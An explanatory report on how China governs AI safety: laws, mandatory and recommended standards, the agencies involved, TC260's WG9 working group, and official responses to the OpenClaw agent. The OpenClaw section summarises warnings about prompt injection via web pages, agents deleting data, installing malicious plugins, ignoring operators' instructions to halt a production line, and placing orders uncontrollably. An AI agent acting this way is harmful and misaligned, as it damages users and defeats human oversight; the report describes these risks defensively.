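# AI safety governance in China: government rules, technical standards and company self-regulation compared

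## What kinds of rules govern AI safety in China, and how binding is each?

China has no single national law on artificial intelligence. The government regulates AI through general laws on cybersecurity and data, through narrower rules that individual agencies have issued since 2022, and through technical standards, most of which are formally voluntary. Companies also make their own commitments, usually through industry associations with ties to the state.

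China may pass a comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), told a press conference that the government would speed up work on one, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin. The legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, an overview by lawyers. Legal scholars have written model laws. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities, but it has no legal force.

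Three groups make and apply the existing rules. Government agencies write the binding rules and punish breaches. The lead agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and public AI services. Standards bodies turn broad legal duties into technical requirements and tests. The main one for AI safety is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which has an AI working group called WG9. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a bulletin from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that WG9 was among nine groups that met in Zhuhai in spring 2026. Companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek build the models, help draft the standards and sign safety pledges.

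### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English-speaking specialists mostly use "AI safety" for preventing accidents and unintended harm, and "AI security" for protection against people who attack or abuse a system. Readers cannot tell from *anquan* in a title which of the two a document covers. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for services that generate text, images, audio or video, uses "Basic security requirements" in its own English title. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" for its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), because it judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

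That standard covers both senses. For safety, a provider has to take technical measures to reduce errors in what its model generates. For security, it has to inspect the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker could plant and later use.

The word also has a political side. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a glossary of Chinese political terms, describes the official concept of "comprehensive national security" as covering politics, the economy and culture, with the protection of Communist Party rule as its main goal. That concept shapes the technical documents. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, pointed out that violations of "core socialist values" come first in GB/T 45654's list of 31 risks. In *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*,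 CSET's translators describe the idea of safety in a draft standard on training data as including people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and censorship of criticism of the Party.

A Chinese company's statement that its model passed a "safety" test may therefore refer largely to political content. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to the 2025 standards, and China Media Project infers that the signatories probably understood "safety" in the pledge in the same Party-led sense. The overlap shows that those ten companies knew the official definition. It is weaker evidence about what else they meant by the word, since a company can screen for political content and also worry that its model could help someone build a weapon.

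### The instruments, from laws to pledges

Chinese legislation has three tiers, and everything below them is a technical document or a promise. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issues administrative regulations. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, usually titled "measures" or "provisions". The Legislation Law, available in English as China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), governs how these bodies make all three, and a lower tier may not contradict a higher one.

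| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind? | What follows a breach | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Penalties under the law itself; prosecution in serious cases | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Yes | Penalties under the regulation | None devoted to AI; the Network Data Security Regulations apply to data that AI services handle |
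| Departmental rule ("measures", "provisions") | CAC and other agencies, often jointly | Yes | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service; fines where a law provides for them | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | Yes | Ban on sale or supply, civil liability, administrative penalties | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
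| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China | Not by itself | Nothing by itself; civil liability if the company has declared that it follows the standard | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
| Industry standard | The ministry or agency in charge of the industry | Generally no | As for GB/T | JR/T 0221-2021, the central bank's standard for evaluating AI algorithms in finance |
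| Association standard | Industry associations and alliances | Only on members who agree to it | Whatever the members agreed; civil liability after a public declaration | The AI industry alliance's 2026 guide to AI agents comes close, but has no standard number |
| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | No | No legal penalty | Guide to deploying and using AI agents (July 2026) |
| Framework | TC260 | No | No legal penalty | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) |
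| Pledge | Companies, through an association | Not in law | Damage to reputation; no fine for the breach alone | AI safety commitments (December 2024) |

The laws at the top of the table contain little about AI. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, added in 2025, commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500 points out that it gives companies no detailed duties. It gives agencies a statutory basis for further rules, however. Most AI-specific duties are in departmental rules, one or two tiers lower.

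Agencies have written those rules one technology at a time. Provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and provisions on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and cloned voices, took effect in 2023. The Interim Measures for generative AI services followed later that year, and measures on labelling AI-generated content came into force in September 2025. Measures on ethics review followed in March 2026, and measures on companion chatbots that imitate human personalities followed in July 2026.

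A ministry may write an industry standard where an industry needs common technical requirements across the country and no recommended national standard exists. Association standards are newer. Until a 2017 reform, government bodies held most of the power to set standards. Associations, chambers of commerce and technology alliances can now write their own, which members adopt by agreement and anyone else may use voluntarily. SESEC's *Standards and legislation in China* describes the new arrangement as a "dual supply" of government standards and market standards.

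Industry associations also publish guidance that is not a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) has its secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). In 2026 CAICT, Tencent's cloud business and others wrote a guide for the alliance on OpenClaw and similar agents, which let a language model run commands and open files on a user's computer. The guide, AIIA (2026), contains principles and a checklist for self-inspection. It is advisory and does not bind members by contract, as a numbered association standard can.

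Practice guides are also advice, but they come from TC260, the committee that drafts national standards. The preface to its draft guide on AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), describes the series as standards-related technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance on laws, policies and current events. The committee adopted rules for drafting and managing the guides in October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*. The guides' advantage is that they can be published quickly. TC260 published its guide to AI agents on 1 July 2026, the same year that OpenClaw became popular. The guide covers agents from assessment until they are taken out of service, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

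Another type of national document, coded GB/Z, also offers non-binding guidance. In 2026 the standards authorities approved eight of these on how AI agents identify, find and communicate with one another, according to Ma's report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. That May, the CAC, the planning commission and MIIT had jointly called for stronger implementation of key national standards on agents, including the protocols that connect them. Agencies can therefore press companies to adopt a document even though it remains voluntary.

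### What separates GB from GB/T

China's Standardization Law distinguishes mandatory standards from recommended ones. The legislature revised it in 2017, and that version, in force since 1 January 2018, is still current, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. Under Article 2, mandatory standards "must be implemented", while the state only "encourages" the adoption of recommended ones, in SESEC's English translation, *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017). Mandatory national standards have the code GB, which abbreviates the Chinese for "national standard", and recommended ones have the code GB/T, in which the T stands for "recommended".

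Article 10 of the Standardization Law limits mandatory standards to technical requirements that protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or that meet the basic needs of economic and social management. Recommended standards cover general technical needs, supplement the mandatory ones and guide industries. The Chinese text, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), requires the authorities to write mandatory standards but only permits them to write recommended ones, although the English translation uses "shall" for both.

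Breaching a mandatory standard has much heavier legal consequences than breaching a recommended one. Article 25 bans producing, selling, importing or providing any product or service that fails a mandatory standard. A company that breaks this ban faces civil liability, penalties under product-quality and consumer-protection law, an entry in its credit record and, if the conduct amounts to a crime, prosecution. The law contains no such list of consequences for recommended standards.

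Article 10, read literally, would support many mandatory standards for AI, because its list includes personal safety and national security. The authorities have made little use of it. Xi and Liu (2026), in *The Reference to Standards in Cybersecurity Laws*, searched the national standards database for titles on network and information security and found 568 national standards, of which five were mandatory. One of the five, the labelling standard GB 45438-2025, concerns AI. Their keywords would miss AI standards under other headings, so the count is incomplete, but recommended standards clearly dominate. The field is also growing fast. China issued 27 national standards on AI in 2025 alone, by Legal 500's count, and in August 2026 a vice minister of MIIT put the number of "key" AI standards at nearly 200, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

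One reason may be that, under rules from 2020, every technical requirement in a mandatory standard must be compulsory, verifiable and workable in practice. Drafters can no longer make a few clauses binding and leave the rest as advice. Tests for AI change within months, and a recommended standard is easier to write and replace.

Even a mandatory standard is not itself law. Chen and Liu (2024) argue in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* that it contains technical requirements rather than legal rights and duties, and that its compulsory force is an "external constraint" that comes from legislation. On this view, mandatory standards (GB) and recommended standards (GB/T) differ less in nature than their labels suggest. The Standardization Law makes every GB binding in advance, whereas a GB/T has to become binding case by case.

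### How a recommended standard comes to bind

The most formal way to make a standard binding is to cite it in a law or rule, because anyone who must obey the provision must then also meet the standard. Xi and Liu distinguish general references, which point to a whole class of standards, from direct ones, which name a particular document. The Cybersecurity Law makes general references in three articles, all to the "mandatory requirements of national standards", which excludes recommended national standards (GB/Ts). Departmental rules, however, can cite GB/Ts. A 2007 rule on grading the security of information systems cites standards directly 16 times, including several GB/Ts. Under that rule, operators must build their systems "in accordance with" the mandatory standard but only "with reference to" the recommended ones.

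Citations can also become outdated. The 2007 rule still names the 2006 editions of standards on operating systems and databases, which new editions replaced in 2019. It also required operators to follow guides that were not published until later, between 2008 and 2012. Xi and Liu estimate that the wording of the Cybersecurity Law covers only about 0.3% of the 1,488 cybersecurity standards of all kinds that they found. They studied technical cybersecurity and left out rules on online content, so the figure does not apply directly to AI, but it suggests that citation alone cannot explain the weight that recommended standards carry in practice.

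Contracts can also make a recommended national standard (GB/T) binding. A customer can write one into a purchase agreement, and a supplier that falls short is then liable for breach of contract. A government body can make conformity a condition of a tender, and a supplier that doesn't conform loses the bid. Recommended standards can apply even when the contract doesn't mention them. If a contract is unclear about quality and the parties cannot settle the point, Article 511 of China's Civil Code applies the mandatory national standard, then the recommended national standard if no mandatory one exists, and then the industry standard.

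A voluntary standard also becomes enforceable once a company publicly declares that it follows the standard. Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires companies to disclose the numbers and names of the standards they follow, whether mandatory, recommended, association or in-house. Their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards, and Article 36 makes the companies civilly liable if they do not. The remedy for breaching a voluntary standard is a civil claim, not the sales ban that applies to products that fail a mandatory national standard (GB). If a company does not disclose its standards, the authorities can order it to, and can publicise its failure if it still refuses.

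For AI services, recommended standards gain force mainly when the regulator uses them as a test. According to Legal 500, nobody can enforce these standards in themselves, but regulators and companies widely refer to them when judging compliance with binding rules. GB/T 45654, according to its introduction, supports testing, evaluation and filing. Filing (*bei'an*, 备案) is the procedure by which a provider submits a public AI service to the CAC before launch. The scope clause also offers the standard as a reference for oversight departments and outside evaluators. A provider that ignores the standard commits no offence, but may be unable to show the CAC that its service is fit to launch. It is less clear how strictly officials apply each clause. CSET's translators doubted that the more demanding parts, such as the limits on using personal information and copyrighted works as training data,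 were enforceable while Chinese developers were competing so hard and replacing their models so quickly.

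## Which government bodies are responsible for AI safety?

No single agency is responsible for AI safety in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces most of the binding rules, but seven other ministries and commissions have powers that affect AI developers. Institutes and centres under these agencies do much of the technical work, including testing models, drafting standards and issuing warnings, but they cannot punish anyone.

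| Body | What it can order, approve or punish | What else it does | Bodies under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes rules for public AI services; handles filings; can order corrections or suspend a service | Guides TC260's work on AI | CNCERT (emergency response) |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Writes rules and industry standards for the technology sector | Warns of software vulnerabilities | CAICT (research and testing); CESI (standards) |
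| Ministry of Public Security | Enforces network security rules; investigates cybercrime | Issues security warnings | Third Research Institute |
| Ministry of State Security | Investigates espionage and other threats to state security | Helps test for cyber vulnerabilities; publishes advice | A security evaluation centre, according to foreign analysts |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Hosts the office that can block foreign investments on security grounds | Coordinates AI policy | National Data Administration |
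| Ministry of Science and Technology | Allocates research funding; helps write the export control list | Advises the leadership on science | None with a large role in AI safety rules |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Enforces product-quality and consumer law | Reports on China's standards work abroad | Standardization Administration, which issues recommended national standards |
| Ministry of Commerce | Licenses or refuses exports of controlled technology | Negotiates on trade | None with a large role in AI safety rules |

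### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The CAC led the drafting of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labelling, and it enforces them. Its most powerful tool is the filing procedure, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services. After a service launches, the CAC can still order the provider to correct a fault or suspend the service.

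The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party. Under a second name, it staffs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body above it. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, now chairs that commission, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

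These ties help explain which risks the CAC took up first. Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years it concentrated on "content security", the risk that AI would disrupt existing controls on online content. Over roughly the last two years it has also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents. In September 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the use of AI in biology.

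The CAC relies on TC260 and CNCERT for technical work. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issues alerts about cyberattacks and dangerous software. It moved from MIIT to the CAC in a 2018 reorganisation, and MIIT now runs its own vulnerability database. TC260 formally belongs to the national standards system, but Sheehan counts it among the CAC's subordinate bodies.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that after the generative AI rules, the CAC stopped rushing to issue binding rules and instead kept its influence through TC260's documents. But the CAC still issues binding rules. In April 2026, it and four other agencies issued the measures on companion chatbots.

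### MIIT, the police and state security

MIIT oversees the use of AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's rules and leads on some rules itself. In spring 2026, for example, MIIT and nine other institutions issued the measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees.

Much of MIIT's influence comes from two institutes. CAICT studies technology policy and tests products, and CESI, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, drafts technical standards. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that resemble foreign AI safety institutes, found that CAICT had been evaluating AI systems since 2018. According to the survey, CAICT probably has strong influence over companies because it runs the AIIA, the industry alliance.

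Neither institute can order a company to do anything, but both help decide what counts as compliance. They plan to write standards for the new ethics reviews, covering risk assessment, procedures and reviewers' skills, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. CAICT has also said it will explore opening a centre that conducts reviews for other organisations. If it does, it will both write standards for the reviews and conduct them.

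The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles cybercrime and the security of company networks. Its 11th Bureau enforces the graded protection system, which requires operators to secure their information systems according to how sensitive those systems are. Asia Society reports that the ministry is paying more attention to vulnerabilities in AI, and that its role overlaps with the CAC's authority over cyberspace. An AI provider with a serious data leak could therefore have to answer to both agencies.

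The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage. It does not license AI services, but Sheehan says it is involved in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. It probably also has a way to influence technical standards. When TC260 set up its AI working group, WG9, in March 2026, one of the four vice-chairs came from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign analysts generally link to the ministry. The others came from CNCERT, CAICT and a police research institute, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

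### Planning, science, standards and trade

The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and strongly influences funding and computing infrastructure. It writes few AI safety rules, but it leads the "AI+" programme, the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. In its 2026 work report, the commission called for AI legislation and faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

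The commission can also, in effect, block foreign investments, because it hosts the office that reviews them for national security. In spring 2026 that office blocked a foreign acquisition of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The decision concerned control of a strategic company and is little evidence of whether its agents were safe to use.

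The National Data Administration, created in 2023 under the commission, is responsible for increasing the economic use of data, while the CAC had concentrated on regulating it. Asia Society reports that companies have resisted early attempts to inventory their data, so the new agency's practical reach is uncertain.

The Ministry of Science and Technology has become a less important regulator. It was probably the lead author of the 2017 national AI development plan, and its expert committees later published principles on AI ethics. It also led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews, but MIIT took over for the final rule on AI. Since 2023 the ministry has served as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, another Party body. It now mainly advises leaders on where the technology is heading and funds large research projects.

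The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces rules on product quality, consumer protection and competition. The Standardization Administration, which sits under it, issues recommended national standards, including those that TC260 drafts. The regulator therefore controls formal approval of standards, while the CAC has more influence over what AI safety standards contain. The regulator also tracks China's standards work abroad, and in November 2026 it reported that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

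The Ministry of Commerce controls exports. On 16 October 2026 it and the science ministry published a draft that would restrict or ban the export of 23 AI technologies, including agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models, and that some technology transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft was published.

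### How joint rules divide the work

Agencies with overlapping mandates often issue rules together. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists five issuers of the companion chatbot measures: the CAC, the planning commission, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. Eight bodies issued MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan for using AI in factories.

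The order of the signatories matters. The CAC comes first on the chatbot measures and MIIT comes first on the manufacturing plan, which matches their main fields. Sheehan notes that the planning commission has been the second signatory on key AI regulations since mid-2023, and he links this to a wider coordinating role that the leadership gave it after ChatGPT's release.

A joint rule gives companies one text to follow instead of several competing ones, but it does not create a single enforcer. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, which seven agencies issued in 2023, each department supervises these services within its own duties. The CAC can suspend a chatbot while the police investigate a crime committed with it. Where two agencies could both claim jurisdiction, as with the security of a network that runs an AI service, the joint signature does not determine which should act first.

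### The OpenClaw episode

The spread of OpenClaw in early 2026 shows how the agencies respond to a new risk before anyone has written a rule for it. The open-source agent appeared in November 2025. Chinese users nicknamed it "lobster" after its logo and queued to have it installed on their laptops (Gordon, *'Raise a lobster'*, 2026). Hefei and Shenzhen issued policies to support its use (Science and Technology Daily, *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent*, 2026).

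On 5 February, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database, the NVDB, that OpenClaw's default settings or a careless installation could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. It urged users to close unnecessary access from the public internet, limit the agent's permissions and encrypt their data. By then Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were already renting out servers on which customers could run OpenClaw (CGTN, 2026), and the warning did not require them to stop.

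CNCERT followed on 10 March with an alert about "extremely fragile" default security settings, according to Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*. It had found that the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click installation. CNCERT warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them when it reads the page. It also warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete data, or install a malicious plugin. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) adds that several medium- and high-severity flaws were already public.

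The NVDB then published more detailed advice, a list of "six dos and six don'ts" drawn up with agent providers and cybersecurity firms. The list, republished by the news site Huanqiu, covers office work, software development, personal assistants and financial trading. For trading, it recommends human review of important steps and an emergency cut-off in case an agent keeps placing orders uncontrollably. Some passages use the word "prohibit", for example about connecting unapproved agents to a company's internal network, but the document as a whole is advisory.

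Other agencies added warnings from their own fields. On 13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were directly exposed to the internet (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Global Times reported that an account affiliated with the state secrets administration had urged government agencies to be extremely cautious. A separate notice to industrial firms, also on Huanqiu, warned that an agent with too many permissions could ignore an operator's instructions and halt a production line. It advised firms to follow existing rules on industrial cybersecurity as well as the NVDB's list.

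The Ministry of State Security published a user manual for the AI agent OpenClaw on 17 March. MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) summarises its main concerns as device takeover, data theft and manipulation. The manual also warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation, a risk that software alerts don't usually cover. Its title, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to Concordia AI, though views don't measure how many people changed their settings.

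The advice then became more systematic. On 22 March CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China issued guidelines with separate recommendations for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 released a draft practice guide that covered OpenClaw from installation to removal and explained how to choose a cloud environment. It published its guide to AI agents in July.

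The AIIA worked with cloud providers to collect good practices and run security tests. Because the major platforms all offered one-click installation, safer defaults there could protect customers who had never read an official warning. The alliance had also organised safety commitments on agents, which 13 companies signed in early February. Its parent, CAICT, worked with university researchers to disclose a vulnerability in OpenClaw and publish a patch.

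These public warnings and guides were not binding, but government bodies and state-run companies, including the largest banks, also gave their own staff binding orders. In March they told staff not to install OpenClaw on work computers, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the notices. Several agencies told employees to report existing installations so that they could be checked and possibly removed. Other notices allowed the software with prior approval. The orders applied only to the staff who received them, so private companies and ordinary users could still use OpenClaw.

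On 8 May the CAC, the planning commission and MIIT issued joint opinions on AI agents in general. Such opinions set policy but cannot create penalties under Chinese law. TC260 also published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. Concordia AI interpreted the report as a move from ad hoc warnings to more systematic governance. Three months after the first alert, the government had still not issued a binding rule specific to agents.

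### Coordination by the Party, and what it leaves unsettled

The Party leadership sets the general direction. In 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people, held its first dedicated meeting on AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. At the meeting, Xi called for faster work on laws, application standards and ethical norms, and for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

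In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official cited that meeting and the "AI+" plan when explaining the agent opinions. The plan aims for agents and other new AI applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027. Agencies therefore have instructions both to spread agents quickly and to keep them under control. City governments were acting on the first instruction when they promoted OpenClaw, while central bodies were acting on the second when they warned about it.

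No single leader below Xi oversees all of these bodies. Cai Qi oversees the CAC, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang is responsible for science policy and economic planning, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees MIIT's field. Asia Society argues that Xi has deliberately balanced these portfolios, and calls the system "fragmented by design". The planning commission is supposed to coordinate the ministries, but the leadership never made that role public. Sheehan has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but says he cannot confirm it.

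There is some evidence of rivalry between agencies. The National Data Administration took over some of the CAC's power over data when it was created, and its first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed in 2024 to run a Chinese AI safety institute. The government instead backed a network of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 and reportedly comes under the planning commission. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Sheehan cautions that outsiders can see little of these disputes and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

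The more consequential gap is in handling frontier risks, which are severe dangers from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Asia Society finds that China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate these risks. Technical institutions such as CAICT and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory can test a model but cannot stop its release. The CAC can hold back a public service, but it built its filing system mainly to control content. WG9 could narrow this gap because the Shanghai laboratory's director chairs it and its leaders include people from several of the agencies with enforcement powers. Sheehan expects WG9 to become important to how the government handles frontier AI, though it drafts standards and cannot itself block a model.

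## Who writes the safety standards?

Government research institutes, state-backed laboratories and companies draft most of China's national AI safety standards together in the technical committee TC260. The state decides which standards they may write and whether to publish the result. Companies have the most influence between those two decisions, when they help write the text and vote on whether a draft is ready for public comment.

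By April 2026, TC260 had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security and was working on over 80 more, according to SESEC. AI standards are a small part of that total. As of January 2025, the committee had published 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three guides on AI security, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System*.

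### Whom TC260 answers to

The Standardization Administration approves TC260's projects and standards, but the committee also follows the CAC in its AI work. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), its general guide to AI risks, describes the committee as working under the CAC's guidance. Two CAC-linked institutes, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the agency's data and technology support centre, helped compile the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC can also propose standards itself.

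However, CESI, an MIIT institute, runs TC260's secretariat, while the CAC guides the committee's AI work. CESI also drafts documents and is listed first among the organisations that wrote TC260's January 2026 guide to AI applications.

### From proposal to published standard

A planned mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for AI agent applications shows the early steps in writing a standard. The CAC proposed it, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, is leading the drafting. WG9 discussed the project at its first meeting, on 31 March 2026. The Standardization Administration (SAC) put it on the official plan with 28 other mandatory standards in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). The notice instructs ministries and technical committees to organise the drafting, collect comments, carry out a technical review and keep strictly to the timetable.

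Working group members vote on a draft before it goes out for public comment. On 18 July 2026 WG9's member organisations voted on six guidance documents on using AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. All six were to go out for comment, according to *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a post by the account 每日新闻摘录 on the news portal Sina. Companies belong to the group, so they can vote alongside the agencies' institutes. The post gives no vote count, so it is hard to judge how many members can oppose a draft without blocking it. After the comment period, the drafters revise the text, the committee reviews it and the authorities decide whether to publish it.

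How long TC260 takes to issue a document depends on the type of document. It released a draft of its AI ethics guidelines on 17 April 2026 and accepted comments for nine days, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). TC260 published the final version on 19 May.

National standards take longer. In May 2024 TC260 released a draft of the standard for generative AI services, later numbered GB/T 45654-2025, and accepted comments until 22 July (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*). The final standard followed in 2025. The drafters could build on TC260-003, a technical document on the same subject that TC260 had issued in early 2024.

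A standard can also be finished after the rule it supports takes effect. WG9 is writing a mandatory standard for companion chatbots to accompany the CAC's measures. The plan was to develop the two in parallel, but the CAC issued its final measures in April 2026, and the drafters now have to revise the standard to match. The measures took effect in July 2026, and WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved in April 2027, according to SESEC. On that schedule, companies will have to comply with the measures for about nine months before the technical requirements are final.

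### The AI safety working group, WG9

TC260 announced WG9 on 20 March 2026 and began recruiting members, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). Until then, a group on emerging technologies that also dealt with quantum computing had handled most of TC260's AI safety work. WG9 has to survey existing AI safety standards, propose an overall system for them and write new ones.

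Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Concordia AI, the four vice-chairs are Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of the police ministry's Third Research Institute and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

No company has a place in the leadership, but companies belong to the wider group, which had 89 member organisations at the first count. Its members included the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. SESEC sees their presence as a sign of growing international engagement. Membership gives these firms access to the group's discussions, but it doesn't show how much influence they have over the text.

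Concordia AI has also joined, so one of the main English-language sources on WG9 now takes part in its work.

The group's workload grew quickly. At its first meeting, it discussed eight new proposals and five standards already under development. One of the new proposals, listed in an agenda published by SESEC (2026), would set security requirements for government use of large models. At its second meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, it discussed 16 proposed national standards. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). That is more than twice the first membership count, so the group had either grown or invited many outsiders.

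On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for 2026, which Concordia AI reads as WG9's most immediate drafting tasks:

1. classifying and grading the security of AI applications
2. assessing how mature an organisation's AI safety capabilities are
3. companion chatbots and similar services that imitate people
4. the safety of AI agents
5. guardrails, meaning controls that detect or block unsafe inputs and outputs
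6. data security and personal information

Most of the six priorities concern products that people already use. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring international recognition of test results. None of the priorities is specifically about frontier risks such as AI help with biological weapons, although work on agents and guardrails could also reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system.

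A new version of TC260's AI Safety Standards System would be a better guide to WG9's ambitions. The January 2025 version lists the standards needed to carry out the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI expected an update to be among WG9's first tasks.

WG9 shares TC260's work on AI standards with the data security group, WG8, which has taken up two proposals that fall under the sixth priority. One would require checks whenever an agent retrieves data, uses a tool or writes to its long-term memory. The other would let users refuse, within four clicks, to have their data used for training.

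### Who drafted the guide to AI applications

TC260's January 2026 draft guide to AI applications names 22 organisations as drafters and ends the list with "etc.". The guide predates WG9 but covers many of the same topics.

| Type of drafter | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes and centres tied to government agencies | 12 | CESI; CNCERT; the CAC's data and technology support centre; the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center; a national research centre for IT security; two institutes in MIIT's field; centres for broadcasting, transport, health, education and emergency management |
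| Technology companies | 6 | Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Huawei, Kuaishou, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), Xiaomi |
| State banks | 2 | Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China |
| Laboratories | 2 | Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, Shanghai AI Innovation Center |

Institutes tied to agencies make up just over half of the named drafting organisations, and technology companies make up about a quarter. No foreign company appears. These shares do not measure influence. The guide names 51 individual drafters but not their employers, so outsiders cannot tell which organisation wrote which clause. A company with one engineer who understands a technical problem may shape the relevant clause more than several institutes do.

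The list shows why so many bodies take part. TC260 planned general guidance for all industries, followed by separate documents for particular ones. The drafters included two banks and centres for broadcasting, education, health and emergency management. Their fields match five of the six that WG9 voted on in July.

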